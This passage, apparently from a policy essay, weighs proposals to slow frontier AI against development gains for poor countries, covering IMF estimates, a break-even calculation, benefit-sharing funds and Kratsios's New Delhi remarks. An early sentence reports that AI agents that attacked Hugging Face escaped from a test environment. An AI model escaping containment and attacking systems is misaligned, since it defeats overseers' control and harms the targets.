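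Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised evaluators the same access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have since given them less than that, partly to protect trade secrets. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed pacing, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public.

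Musk's version would be a worse trade-off for poor countries, because people in Lusaka would wait for better products while developers kept building and testing more dangerous models in private. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, so keeping a model off the market would not have stopped them.

Under either version, a clinic could keep using the models already on sale, engineers could keep adapting open-weight models, and developers could still cut their prices. But Amodei attached conditions about China that might harm poor countries more than the slowdown would. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Many of the open-weight models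 that developing countries rely on are Chinese. If these measures worked, the free models available to a ministry in Dhaka might improve more slowly, even if nobody meant to restrict Bangladesh. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping applies more to these conditions than to the slowdown.

### What economists expect poor countries to gain

The most detailed estimate for Africa comes from economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In *Unlocking the Potential*, Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's output over ten years, or nearly half a percentage point of growth a year. This is their high-adoption scenario, and they warn that it will not happen automatically. Governments would first have to improve electricity supply, digital networks and skills, and bring AI into farming and public services. Under present conditions, they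 expect a gain of only 0.4%. *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (IPS, 2026), an opinion article by three of the economists, gives the gain as 0.2%, but in the paper that figure is the gain in productivity before any extra investment.

For each sector, the method multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the share of firms or workers who use it and by the percentage it cuts from the cost of those tasks. It then weights each result by the sector's size and adds them up. If AI affects 30% of the tasks in banking, 10% of banks use it, and it cuts the cost of those tasks by 30%, productivity in banking rises by 0.9%. If three times as many banks use it, the gain triples, even if the technology gets no better.

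The table shows where the 4% comes from.

| Source of the gain | Percentage points over ten years |
|---|---|
| Present conditions | 0.2 |
| Use of AI in more sectors | 0.3 |
| Adoption at the rates of richer regions | 0.8 |
| Higher productivity in farming | 0.8 |
| Extra investment | 1.9 |
| **Total** | **4.0** |

Nearly half of the total is investment that the economists assume will follow the rise in productivity. That assumption is optimistic for a continent where, by their own account, venture capital funding fell to about $2.2 billion in 2024 and four countries received 84% of it.

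The World Bank sounds more hopeful. In *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), its August announcement of its annual development report, it said AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It attached similar conditions, saying governments must act swiftly to close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions.

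The Bank's job figures, published by MyJoyOnline, are more modest than this claim. AI could make 16.2% of jobs in developing economies meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7% in rich countries. Generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in developing economies at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in rich countries. Schindler and colleagues are more pessimistic about Sub-Saharan Africa, where they think AI could replace about 13% of jobs and help with about 10%. If they are right, a delay would postpone some losses as well as gains.

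### An illustrative break-even calculation

A rough calculation, based on the IMF economists' hopeful scenario, can illustrate how large a risk would justify a delay. It assumes that the gains rise evenly, so that AI adds 0.4% to output in the first year, 0.8% in the second, and 4% in the tenth.

A one-year delay moves every gain back by a year, so output is 0.4% lower in each of the ten years. That adds up to 4% of one year's output if later losses count as much as earlier ones. Sub-Saharan Africa, which produces roughly $2 trillion a year, would lose about $80 billion. A two-year delay would lower output by 0.4% in the first year and 0.8% in each of the other nine, for a total of 7.6% of one year's output.

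Let Δ*p* be the amount by which the delay lowers the chance that a catastrophe hits the region, and let *L* be the loss if it does, measured in years of output. A one-year delay pays for itself if

Δ*p* × *L* > 0.04.

The table gives the smallest reduction in risk, in percentage points, that would justify each delay.

| Loss from the catastrophe | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7% of one year's output | 57 | Cannot pay |
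| Half a year's output | 8 | 15 |
| One year's output | 4 | 7.6 |
| Ten years' output | 0.4 | 0.76 |

The loss in the first row is about as bad as a severe recession. Even the highest estimate of Costa Rica's losses from the 2022 cyberattacks, 2.4% of a year's output, was much smaller. A slowdown that only prevented attacks of that size would do Africa more harm than good. The last row could represent a disaster that left output a fifth lower for fifty years, and a very small reduction in the chance of that would justify waiting a year.

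Economic output is a poor measure of the worst disasters, because it hardly changes when an old farmer dies. The calculation therefore understates the harm of a deadly pandemic, and it can't account for extinction at all.

The answer also depends on who estimates the risk. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe costing ten years' output at 5% and another puts it at 1%, and both expect a one-year delay to cut that chance by a tenth. By the first expert's estimate, the delay removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, which is barely enough to justify it. By the second's, it removes 0.1 points, a quarter of what would be needed.

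Amodei, whose company has an interest in the answer, gives no figure for how much a delay would reduce the risk. He wants a slowdown that doesn't sacrifice his industry's commercial advantage or America's lead. A delay might reduce the risk less than he hopes, or not at all if less careful developers caught up in the meantime.

The expected gains from AI matter just as much. Under present conditions, Schindler and colleagues expect a tenth of the gain, so a delay would sacrifice only a tenth as much. In the last row, the delay would then need to remove only 0.04 points of risk to be worthwhile, and both experts would support it. The countries least able to use AI would lose the least by waiting, which is an argument for slowing down, but it also means they stand to gain the least from AI.

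Taken literally, the World Bank's claim supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose output would normally grow by 1.5% a year, and AI packs a hundred years of that growth into ten. A one-year delay would then leave output about an eighth lower in every year of the decade, and the losses would add up to roughly three times today's annual output. To justify those losses, the delay would have to cut the chance of losing ten years of today's output by about 31 percentage points. Few people who worry about AI think a one-year delay could reduce the risk that much. But the Bank's claim depends on closing gaps that would remain even if frontier models kept improving at full speed.

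### Whether pacing would delay adoption

The calculation assumes that delaying frontier AI by a year delays its benefits everywhere by a year. This is probably wrong for most of the gains in the IMF paper, because things other than the pace of frontier AI are holding them back.

About 670 million people have no electricity, and 85% of them live in Sub-Saharan Africa. According to Schindler and colleagues, about 35 million people get access each year, but population growth reduces the net gain to 5 million. At that rate, connecting the rest would take more than a century. In the region, 78% of firms report routine power cuts, which cost them an average of 8.4% of their annual sales. A shopkeeper in Lagos who loses power every afternoon would get no more hours of use from a better AI model than from the one she has now.

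The other obstacles are similar:

- **Connectivity:** In 2024, 38% of people in Africa used the internet, compared with 68% worldwide. Smartphones made up only about 55% of mobile connections in Sub-Saharan Africa in 2023.
- **Skills:** About 9% of young people in the region enrol in higher education, against about 40% worldwide. Only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have reliable access to the computing power they need for research.
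- **Money:** The World Bank warned in June 2026 that debt and weak investment leave the poorest countries with little capacity to build what they need, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026).

According to Microsoft estimates cited by Schindler and colleagues, fewer than one in ten people in Sub-Saharan Africa use AI, and the rate in Europe is two to three times as high. The estimates are uncertain for a region where most people go online by phone, because Microsoft bases them on activity on Windows computers and then adjusts for phone use. Still, models that Europeans already use widely are also on sale in Africa, and most Africans are not using them.

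Field studies suggest that older models can do a great deal. In Nigeria, secondary school pupils who used a chatbot tutor for six weeks made gains that researchers equated to about two years of ordinary schooling. The pupils also got extra lessons with a teacher present, so the chatbot may not account for all of the gains. In Kenya, clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits. Both projects used OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier, which are now far behind the frontier. Farmers who used a service that sends advice by text message had yields 16.6% higher than similar farmers over one season, though the study did not assign the service at random.

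These results leave years of work for any government that wants to spread existing AI. The World Bank seems to agree. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said developing countries "do not need large models or big data centres" (quoted in B360, *World Bank warns developing countries to embrace AI or be left behind*, 2026). Gaurav Nayyar, also of the Bank, said models trained from scratch on local languages now do better in those languages than some other models (reported in The National, 2026). A laboratory in Nairobi could build such a model during a slowdown.

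But the IMF paper is weaker evidence on this point than it looks. It says that gains depend less on frontier capabilities than on how many tasks AI affects, how many people use it and how much it saves, but better models can change all three. The paper itself says adoption should rise as AI becomes more capable, and it cites newer studies in which programmers gained almost 60%, twice the saving that economists commonly assume. A model that understands spoken Hausa well could also reach farmers who can't read, and power lines or training courses couldn't substitute for it.

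Pacing could also slow the cheap models that follow the frontier. Schindler and colleagues point to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model that African developers use with affordable cloud services. Developers of such models learn from the leading developers, so if new ideas from the leaders pause, users of the cheaper models may feel the effect a year or so later.

A delay could do the most harm by slowing science. The IMF estimates mostly leave out discoveries that AI might make, and Amodei believes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. If a delay held back a treatment that would halve those deaths, about 300,000 more people would die for each year of delay, a far greater harm than losing 0.4% of output. Nobody knows whether such a treatment is close, and running trials and building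 factories would take time even with AI's help. But people who favour slowing down should take this possible loss as seriously as the possible catastrophe. They could also reduce it by letting medical researchers use the best models while limiting more dangerous work.

For ordinary business and public services, a year's delay in frontier AI would probably cost Sub-Saharan Africa much less than 4% of a year's output. South Africa, Mauritius and the larger cities elsewhere in the region would lose more, because they have more of the office work that AI can already speed up and are better equipped to use new models.

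### Slowing down as a chance to catch up

Some people in the Global South have their own reasons for wanting AI to slow down. One is Rachel Adams, who founded the South African research organisation Global Center on AI Governance and helped write the African safety agenda. In her book *The New Empire of AI* (2024), she argues that the race to build AI deepens the divide between rich and poor countries. Africans supply the industry with minerals, data and cheap labour, while most of the wealth goes elsewhere.

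If Adams is right, the cost of waiting is the wrong thing to measure. An African country that gains 0.4% from AI while Europe gains several times as much will be slightly richer but further behind, with less power to bargain over trade, data and standards. Schindler and colleagues share part of this concern. They write that the main risk for the region is "not disruption but irrelevance", and that AI adoption elsewhere could widen the productivity gap. They want Africa to speed up, whereas Adams also wants the leaders to slow down.

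Pacing would give her only part of what she wants. It would slow the invention of new capabilities, but companies in rich countries could spend the time deploying existing models more widely. An insurer in Frankfurt has reliable power and trained staff, so it would probably gain more from an extra year than a cooperative in rural Malawi. The gap in AI use could keep growing even while frontier models barely improved.

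A year or two is also short for the work Africa needs to do. A government can write rules for buying AI in that time, or train a few hundred nurses to use a diagnostic tool, but building a power station or a national grid takes much longer. The extra time would most help regulators, who could learn to test one generation of models before the next arrived.

### Who should bear the cost

Critics from civil society have proposed applying the climate principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI. The principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which based it on countries' different contributions to environmental damage. The UN climate convention of the same year added that countries' capabilities matter too, and that developed countries should take the lead.

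Applied to frontier AI, the principle would put nearly all the duty to slow down on the United States and China, whose developers create most of the risk and are best able to reduce it. Zambia would share the common responsibility in smaller ways, such as reporting serious incidents, but would have no duty to use less AI.

The climate talks also show how the principle can fail. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits only for developed countries. The US Senate had voted 95–0 that July against any treaty that limited American emissions without new commitments from developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. China, which had no limit, became the world's largest emitter about ten years later. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target.

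An exemption like this would be even more dangerous for AI, because one reckless developer might cause a catastrophe alone, whereas a small country's emissions add little to the total. If the United Arab Emirates claimed an exemption as a developing country and then trained a frontier model, it could undo the slowdown. The duty should therefore depend on what a developer builds, not where it is based. Most countries in the Global South would still have no frontier AI development to slow, and China couldn't avoid the duty by calling itself a developing country.

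Historical responsibility is also a weaker argument for AI than for climate change, because carbon dioxide from a factory in 1950 is still warming the planet, while a model from 2023 poses little danger now. The better reason to charge the leading developers is that they are creating the risk today and profiting from it.

They could afford to pay for the delay. If a one-year delay cost Sub-Saharan Africa $80 billion over ten years, full compensation would cost $8 billion a year. Schindler and colleagues cite a projection that the five largest technology companies will spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. A year's compensation would be a little over 1% of that.

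It is harder to say whether they owe it. A company that delays a model's release by a year hasn't taken anything from Zambia, and nobody has a right to next year's product. But if governments impose the delay to protect everyone, it is unfair to leave the poorest users to bear their own losses. Their claim is strongest when a government stops a willing seller, for instance by refusing a licence for chips, because the buyer then loses something it was ready to pay for.

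## Whether funds and benefit-sharing answer the objection

Paying poor countries for a slowdown is one form of a broader deal that supporters of AI safety governance could offer their critics. A country would accept common safety rules, such as reporting serious incidents and checking who rents chips in its data centres. In return it would get money, training, computing power or access to models. Researchers use the term "benefit-sharing" for giving countries that don't build AI part of the gains from it, or access to it.

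No government has made the full offer of benefits in exchange for accepting safety rules. The funds and training programmes that officials have proposed or started look more like ordinary aid, with no published requirement that recipients accept such rules. The best evidence on whether this exchange could work comes from older agreements on the ozone layer, nuclear technology and influenza.

### What countries could share

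A donor could share AI with Zambia through cheap subscriptions to an American model or through a rack of chips in Lusaka, but the two would leave Zambia in very different positions. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues, describes three motives for sharing. Donors may want to help poorer countries grow, to help them control their own technology, or to gain something for themselves, such as partners in AI governance. These motives can conflict. A donor looking for allies may prefer to give cloud accounts that it can withdraw, while one that cares about Zambia's independence would pay for the chips and hand over control of them.

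Dennis and colleagues also distinguish three things to share: the inputs needed to make and use AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI. The table divides these further and matches each form of sharing to the version of the objection it could answer.

| Form | What the country gets | What it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cash fund | Grants for data, networks and staff | The development objection, if the country chooses how to spend the money |
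| Training | Courses for officials, engineers and regulators | Part of the development objection, including present harms if regulators learn to test products |
| Shared computing | Time on chips that several countries use | The access objection, if nobody outside can cut off the supply |
| Model access | Free or cheap use of a model, or its published weights | The access objection, and weights answer it better than an account |
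| Share of profits | Payments from successful developers | The development objection, and the complaint that a few companies keep the gains |

Nothing in the table answers the consent objection. A country could receive all five and still have no vote on the safety rules.

The best-known plan for sharing profits is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A developer would promise to give away part of any profit above a very high threshold. In their illustration, it would give 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is now roughly $115 trillion, so payments would start at a profit of about $115 billion a year. A developer that earned $215 billion would owe $1 billion. One that earned ten times as much would owe about $210 billion. Few companies are near the threshold,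 so making the promise costs a developer little today, and a clinic in Malawi would get no money from it this year.

### What donors have promised and paid

The main proposal for the poorest countries is a Global Fund for AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set it out for the General Assembly in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to those that develop large models. The fund would concentrate on the bottom tier, where private investors expect too little return. It would pay for a national AI strategy, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024, and for a minimum level of skilled staff, computing power, local data and adaptable models. Guterres estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries up one tier in two to four years.

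The UN counts 92 member states as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing countries. If they divided $3 billion equally over four years, each would get about $8 million a year. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 460 advanced chips around the clock and leave nothing for salaries or data. A university could adapt open-weight models with far fewer chips, so the money would be useful, but it wouldn't let any of these countries catch up. The largest technology companies may spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, or about $3 billion every day and a half.

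Nobody has publicly promised the money for the fund. In February 2026 Guterres set the target at $3 billion, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to UN India. The fund was still a proposal when he spoke in Bridgetown in November, as WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported. The summit's closing call named no donors and contained no firm financial commitments, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The UN's progress page for the fund, *Objective 5.9*, lists one milestone as completed, the submission of the report on financing.

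Guterres also suggested ways to raise money without relying on aid budgets. Technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions. He cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. The precedent is encouraging, but raising that sum took almost twenty years, and France and other countries made the charge compulsory, whereas companies could stop a voluntary donation in a bad year.

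Other promises are larger, but their funding is hard to trace. Participants at a 2025 summit in Rwanda resolved to set up a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. Guterres warned in the same report that several announcements of this kind had no clear source of funding. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from recent schemes.

The United Arab Emirates launched a $1 billion initiative for Africa in November 2025. A year later, an official said a little over 10% of it was being deployed (Khaleej Times, *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries*, 2026). The initiative runs through Abu Dhabi's export finance office, which helps Emirati companies sell abroad and can lend to governments that buy from them. An African health ministry may get a good data system this way, but it may also take on debt, and it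 would have few suppliers to choose from.

China has made its offers alongside its new World AI Cooperation Organization. Imran Khalid, a columnist who strongly favours the project, wrote in the Mail & Guardian (2026) that China promised 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years, and promised to help 30 more countries use Mazu, a Chinese weather-warning system that more than 40 national weather agencies already use. That is 1,000 training places a year, or about seven for each of 150 developing countries, and some may be for short seminars. The weather system is a more concrete benefit, because a government can see whether a storm warning arrives in time.

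In October China published a report on two years of its wider capacity-building plan and invited more countries to join the organization, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said every country should gain the underlying capability to develop AI independently. Taken literally, this would require China to share chips as well as courses, but China is itself short of advanced chips.

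The UN also supports a network of training and research centres. By the time of the New Delhi summit, 14 countries had nominated institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. The network formally started in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with 19 countries and nearly 30 centres and organisations. That count comes from CGAIG's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026). CGAIG is the Fudan University centre that represents China in the network and led the planning of its interim secretariat. Guterres counted 27 centres in November. These figures count institutions, many of which already existed, and don't show how many people the network has trained or what it has spent. In CGAIG's *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact* (2026), Mehdi Snene, a UN adviser on technology, accepts that the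 network can't fill every gap in governance.

Charities could pay for things that neither companies nor governments will. Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) describes a white paper by the Emirates Foundation and the consultancy Oliver Wyman that lists local-language data, independent evaluation and technicians to keep a system working after a trial ends. But less than 1% of AI investment goes to social purposes. Most grants also last only one to three years, while a good testing institute may take ten years to build.

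### How sharing can spread the danger

A team with enough computing power to adapt an open-weight model to Hausa can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The risk a donor adds depends on what it gives. Funding language recordings or a course for hospital regulators adds almost no risk. A shared computing centre adds more, although its operator can check who uses the chips. If the donor provides accounts on a developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse and close them, but no one can control how published weights are used.

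The controls that make sharing safer also make the recipient more dependent. A company that can cut off a criminal gang in Accra within an hour can do the same to Ghana's health ministry. A contract could partly remedy this by letting the company suspend a government service only for a listed reason, after notice, and with an appeal to someone outside the company. This would protect the ministry in a commercial dispute, but perhaps not against an order from the US government.

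Sharing can also change what recipients want. A country with reliable access to good models has less reason to build its own frontier model, so there may be fewer developers to watch. But if a country's clinics relied on a share of AI profits, its government would have a reason to oppose slowing AI development, since that could reduce the payments.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has decades of experience with this problem. Helping countries use nuclear technology peacefully is part of the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency's technical cooperation programme now works in about 150 countries, funded by roughly €100 million a year in voluntary contributions. Most of the work has little to do with power stations. For instance, the programme helps hospitals treat cancer with radiation, and in the 1990s it helped Zanzibar eradicate the tsetse fly, which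 spreads disease among cattle, by releasing males sterilised by radiation.

"Talking Peace, Making Weapons" (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) examined the programme's risks using data from 1971 to 2001. It found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making uranium fuel and dealing with it after use. Some of those governments may have asked for the help because they already wanted a bomb, so the help may not have caused all of the difference. The finding still supports sorting assistance by how dangerous it is, since some assistance, such as a cancer machine in Zambia or a Hausa speech dataset, is not a step towards a weapon.

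The agency can also withdraw help. In 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, the agency's board suspended 22 of 55 Iranian projects. But a country doesn't have to join the nuclear treaty to receive assistance, and Pakistan, which never joined, has received it regularly. The programme has done a lot of good as aid, but it is a weak example of paying countries to accept rules. Developing countries have complained for decades that voluntary contributions make its budget unpredictable, and a Global Fund for AI financed the same way would have the same problem.

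### Why the ozone fund worked

The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol is the best case for paying countries to accept common rules. Rich countries have paid in well over $4 billion since 1991 and agreed on a record budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The fund has supported projects in more than 140 developing countries. Those countries had until 2010 to stop making and using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Almost all of them did, apart from small exemptions for uses such as medical inhalers.

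The fund pays only the extra cost of obeying the rules. Suppose a refrigerator factory in Ghana has to stop using CFCs. New equipment costs $1.2 million, but the factory would have had to spend $200,000 repairing its old machines anyway. The fund pays the other $1 million in stages as the factory makes the change. Because each grant is tied to a particular duty, donors know what their money is for and the factory's owner doesn't lose money by complying.

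Several other things helped. Donors owe contributions on a fixed scale, so the fund doesn't depend on annual generosity, though some have paid late. Developing countries hold half of the committee seats, which gave them a real say in the spending. The parties wrote into the treaty that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty made it expensive not to join.

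Outsiders could also detect cheating on the CFC ban by measuring the air, a method that can't detect the secret training of a dangerous AI model. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and scientists later used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell again.

AI also differs from refrigerators in that most poor countries have no frontier developers, so they would have to change very little to comply with frontier safety rules. They have no factories to convert, and a payment for compliance can easily become general aid labeled as safety funding. A fund could avoid this by paying for specific duties, such as receiving incident reports and checking imported models. If a national office for these two duties cost $500,000 a year, offices in 100 countries would cost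 $50 million a year, and $1 billion would keep them all open for 20 years. The poorest countries would gain offices they need anyway, and the countries with frontier developers would hear about failures sooner.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, wants something similar. In Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, an interview before the Bridgetown summit, he said that one aim of the meeting was to make the case for spending more on national capacity to evaluate AI, and that AI risks don't arise only at the frontier. An office like this could test a clinic's chatbot for bad advice as well as pass on warnings about dangerous agents. It would therefore also answer part of the development objection, though it would do nothing about electricity or jobs.

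### When poor countries have something to trade

Indonesia got a better deal on influenza by withholding virus samples that others needed. For decades, countries had sent flu viruses for free to World Health Organization (WHO) laboratories, and companies used them to make vaccines. H5N1 bird flu was killing more people in Indonesia than anywhere else when the country's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking. Indonesia could expect to wait behind richer buyers for a vaccine made from its own virus. Around the start of 2007, it stopped sending samples.

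Indonesia's refusal to share flu viruses was dangerous for everyone, including Indonesians, because scientists abroad could no longer follow how the virus was changing. It also forced a negotiation that polite requests had not. In 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. Companies that use WHO's flu network pay half of its running costs, about $28 million a year. Manufacturers that receive the viruses sign contracts that should give WHO about a tenth of their vaccine in a flu pandemic. Companies have paid their contributions, but there has not yet been a flu pandemic to test whether manufacturers will deliver the vaccine.

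The framework didn't cover the coronavirus. In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement meant to extend the exchange to other pathogens. Participating manufacturers would donate at least 10% of the vaccines, medicines and tests they make during a pandemic and set aside more at affordable prices, up to a target of 20% in all. The members agreed on the principle of sharing but left the terms to an annex that they aimed to finish by May 2026. The agreement can't open for signature until they adopt the annex.

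Poor countries have less to bargain with over AI. One possible asset is data. The South Centre, the organisation of developing countries that spoke at the Geneva dialogue, wants governments to treat it as a sovereign resource. Developers can't easily do without voice recordings or medical records that exist nowhere else. But they have already copied most of the public text on the web, and governments can't take it back.

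Withholding data would also hurt the people it was meant to help. According to Gates Foundation figures in Khaleej Times, leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English and more than 60% in Yoruba. If Nigeria refused to share recordings, Yoruba speakers would wait longer for a system that understands them. A licence would serve them better. Nigeria could let developers use the recordings on condition that they publish the resulting speech model or sell it cheaply to Nigerian hospitals.

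### Access without capability

In its statement to the Geneva dialogue, the South Centre supported the Global Fund but warned that access to AI "does not amount to inclusion" unless countries build the capability to use it. The dialogue's co-chairs similarly wrote that countries should build "capacity, not access alone", the UN Innovation Network reported.

The warning applies well to free accounts on a foreign model. Suppose a developer gives Malawi's health ministry two free years of its best model. Staff build a system for sorting patients around it, and nobody learns to run or test an alternative. In the third year the developer charges the full price. The ministry must then pay or rebuild its system, and it has less bargaining power than before the gift.

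Training alone can also fail, because an engineer who learns to adapt models but has no chips at home may take a job in London or work through the cloud service of whichever company taught the course. The results of training are also easy to exaggerate. Guterres's financing report cites a German programme for policymakers in which more than 87% of graduates had "implemented national AI strategies" within 18 months. No single official can implement a national strategy, so the figure probably means that the graduates worked on one, which is little evidence that anyone in their countries can test a model.

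Shared computing would make the training more useful. Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed that governments, companies and charities set up regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Chatham House cites similar existing efforts, including a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African scheme that builds models for local languages and charges in local currencies. Charging in kwacha or naira, which foreign cloud companies rarely do, protects users when their currency falls against the dollar.

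Funding doesn't help a country buy chips that suppliers aren't allowed to sell to it. Pakistan could receive its full share of the Global Fund and still need American permission to import the hardware. A shared computing pool in a neighbouring country might help, if American rules let Pakistanis use it. Where licences are the barrier, donors can answer the access objection only if the US government also promises to grant them, which it hasn't done.

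The UN's scientific panel is more hopeful about what countries can do with modest means. In a brief published shortly before the Bridgetown summit, it argued that countries can adapt open-weight models using rented computing power and local data, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported. It also found that data and the rules for managing it are the most reusable things a country can pay for but attract the least investment, which suggests a small fund should start there. A carefully checked set of Hausa medical questions will still belong to Nigeria when it changes supplier, and engineers can use it to train one model and test the next. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* also summarises the panel's point that test sets made with native speakers let countries check for themselves how a system performs.

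### Why money doesn't supply consent

Many governments would probably welcome funds and benefit-sharing. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. A fund might therefore win over finance ministries without satisfying the civil society groups that want companies restrained.

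Accepting the money would not mean that a government had helped write the rules. Barbados could freely accept $5 million to adopt a standard that others had drafted, and be better off, without ever having had a chance to change a clause such as one that gave incident reports only to countries with frontier developers. A poorer government with an unpaid debt might feel unable to refuse the money, in which case its consent would be less convincing evidence that the rules are fair.

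The South Centre wants financing, and it separately holds that discussions of AI governance are legitimate only if developing countries have an "equal voice" in them. Mia Mottley made a similar argument in Bridgetown, where, according to Xinhua, she said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

The design of a fund can give recipients some influence. Guterres proposes a steering committee that includes "representatives of beneficiaries" alongside donors and UN bodies, but he doesn't specify how many seats they would get. The ozone fund's equal division of seats would be a better model. Even that would only give Malawi a vote on how to spend the money. In the ozone case, developing countries won both the fund and a vote on the rules themselves in the same negotiation.

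Governments could try the same with AI at the second Global Dialogue, which Gill expects in New York in May 2027. They would have to negotiate the safety duties and the money together, before either text is final. Donors have not yet provided the money, and they would also have to accept that recipients might change the rules, which most of them would find harder.

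## Development arguments used to resist oversight

Some governments and companies that offer to help poor countries also argue that the world needs no common rules on AI. They are often the ones those rules would bind, so critics accuse them of using other people's poverty as an excuse to avoid oversight.

### Who gains when there is no rule

The charge starts from who would have to comply. A treaty requiring independent tests of every frontier model before release, for example, would apply to a few companies, mostly in the United States and China. Malawi has no frontier developer, so it would have nothing to comply with, though Malawians might wait a few weeks longer for new products. If an American official opposed the treaty for Malawi's sake, nearly all of the relief from testing would go to companies in California.

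Appealing to poverty presents a company's wish to avoid costs as a moral claim, and it makes people who want rules look indifferent to the poor. The speaker also doesn't have to deliver anything for the poor, because the argument has succeeded once the rule is gone.

People accused of using development as a pretext for resisting oversight have a good reply. Many governments of poor countries do say that they want faster adoption and fear exclusion, so an American who repeats this isn't inventing it. People can also profit from saying something true, as a company that sells mosquito nets does when it tells people that nets prevent malaria. To support the charge, critics need evidence that the speaker would oppose the rule whatever its effect on poor countries.

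### Kratsios in New Delhi

The most prominent target is Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who led the American delegation to the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, welcomed the summits' move from "safety" to "action" and "impact" but suspected that the change was mostly cosmetic. His argument ran roughly like this:

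1. International forums, such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, keep up a "general atmosphere of fear". Fear could leave AI unused, as he thinks it did nuclear power.
2. A focus on safety and "speculative risks" discourages competition, protects established companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy.
3. Developing countries are already falling behind at a decisive moment.
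4. Each country should therefore govern AI for itself and reject global governance.
5. It should quickly adopt the best technology on sale, which is American, and let its own companies build on that.

The third step is true on most measures, including the IMF's figures for Africa, but the first is weak. When Kratsios spoke, the Global Dialogue had held only a launch session, in September 2025. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that delegates there focused on AI's social, economic and scientific effects, and that many praised its potential.

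The argument depends mostly on its second step, for which Kratsios offered little support. His one example of a rule that kept AI from other countries was the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", which he said had put India in a second tier. That framework was an American export control, and no international body had any part in it. When he explained what holds developing countries back, he named shortages of money and technical skill, not safety rules.

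The fourth step does not follow either, because Kenya could buy an American data centre, train its engineers on it and also belong to a treaty on testing frontier models.

Kratsios called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that serve as excuses for central control. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint, in the same speech, that developing countries are falling behind. That is a complaint about inequality, and most of those countries' delegates would have described it that way.

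### The American export programme

Kratsios's remedy was the American AI Exports Program, through which the US government helps companies sell the American "stack" abroad. The stack is everything a country needs to run AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the additions that he announced:

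- **National Champions Initiative:** The Commerce Department will include a partner country's leading AI companies in the package that the country buys.
- **Tech Prosperity Corps:** A new branch of the Peace Corps will send technically skilled volunteers to help run AI in public services.
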